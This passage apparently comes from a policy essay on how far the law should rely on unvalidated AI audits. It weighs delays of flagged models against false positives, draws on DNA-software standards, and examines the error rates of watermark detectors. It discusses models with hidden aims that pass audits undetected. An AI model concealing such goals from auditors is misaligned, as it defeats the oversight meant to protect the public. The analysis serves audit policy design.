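Supporters of precaution would act on a finding before anyone had validated the method, because waiting may leave a dangerous model in use. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) comes close to this position in a letter it and other organizations sent to Senate leaders. They wrote that the most advanced systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" and asked for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits. They did not say how much weight an audit with unknown error rates should have. Hashim and colleagues make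 a related point when they call the SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay "a very, very long wait".

In the previous section's example, delaying all 64 flagged models would stop 15 that had the hidden aim and needlessly delay 49 that did not. This precaution would be worthwhile if stopping one dangerous model prevented more than about 3.3 times the harm caused by one needless delay. That condition is easy to meet for a model that could cause a catastrophe. But few people would accept 49 wrongful convictions in exchange for 15 correct ones.

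But precaution requires more than audits. In the example, the auditor would also pass five models that had the aim. Anthropic's audits before release did not reveal how serious its models' problems were. If regulators treated a passed audit as proof of safety, an unvalidated method could make them less careful.

The graded approach seems the most reasonable of the three, provided it allows short precautionary delays. A delay of a few weeks is easy to reverse and gives auditors time to check a finding. A large fine, a permanent ban or a court judgment that a company knowingly released a deceptive model is harder to undo, so each should require measured error rates.

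### Compliance without validation

Any of these approaches could fail if the law accepted compliance with an auditing standard as proof that the audit worked. This has already happened with software that estimates whether a suspect contributed to a DNA mixture. In 2020 a forensic standards body issued ASB 018, a standard for testing such software. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) compared the standard with five published reports of laboratories' tests of the software before they used it in casework.

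All five tests could count as compliant with ASB 018, but they fell short of its goals. The standard's developers wanted laboratories to find where the software failed and limit its use accordingly. The laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. They also left out details an outsider would need to check their claims. The standard's wording allowed this because it requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" some issues without specifying what they must test.

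Five public reports are a small and possibly unrepresentative sample, and Jin and colleagues did not show that the software gave wrong answers. But compliance can affect whether courts admit the software's results. In United States v. Anderson, a federal court counted it in favour of admission. Judges in two other federal cases excluded results because the DNA samples fell outside the range that the laboratory had tested, a protection that defendants lose when a laboratory sets no limits.

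Tamim and Khan show that even a requirement to measure error rates can be too weak. They tested three methods of watermarking, in which an AI system adds a statistical pattern to its text so that software can later recognize the text as machine-made. They scored each method out of 60 for use as evidence. Each method also had to pass three checks, one of which required documented error rates.

The watermarking method Unigram passed all three checks and scored 40, just enough for a rating of "conditionally forensic ready". Yet its detector missed 25 of 30 watermarked texts, and paraphrasing removed the watermark in all 41 test runs that began with a text the detector had recognized. The check on error rates required researchers to know the rates but did not require them to be low.

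Tamim and Khan call the Unigram watermark forensically useless, which goes too far. Its detector flagged none of 237 control texts, so a positive result may still be good evidence that a text carries the watermark, though a negative result shows almost nothing. Their results for Google's SynthID-Text depend on how they counted inconclusive answers. They report that its detector missed 24 of 30 watermarked texts, but it apparently called all 24 uncertain, so leaving out inconclusive answers would give no misses. They tested an open-source version, not the system Google uses.

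A law on AI audits could avoid both failures by setting a maximum false positive rate and a minimum sensitivity for each use of a finding, and by stating how to count inconclusive results. It could also require auditors to publish their test results and say which kinds of models and behaviours the tests covered. Jin and colleagues recommend that a standard specify the minimum work an auditor must do, and that people other than its users help write it. For AI audits, that would mean including people a wrong finding could harm, along with developers and the auditors they pay.
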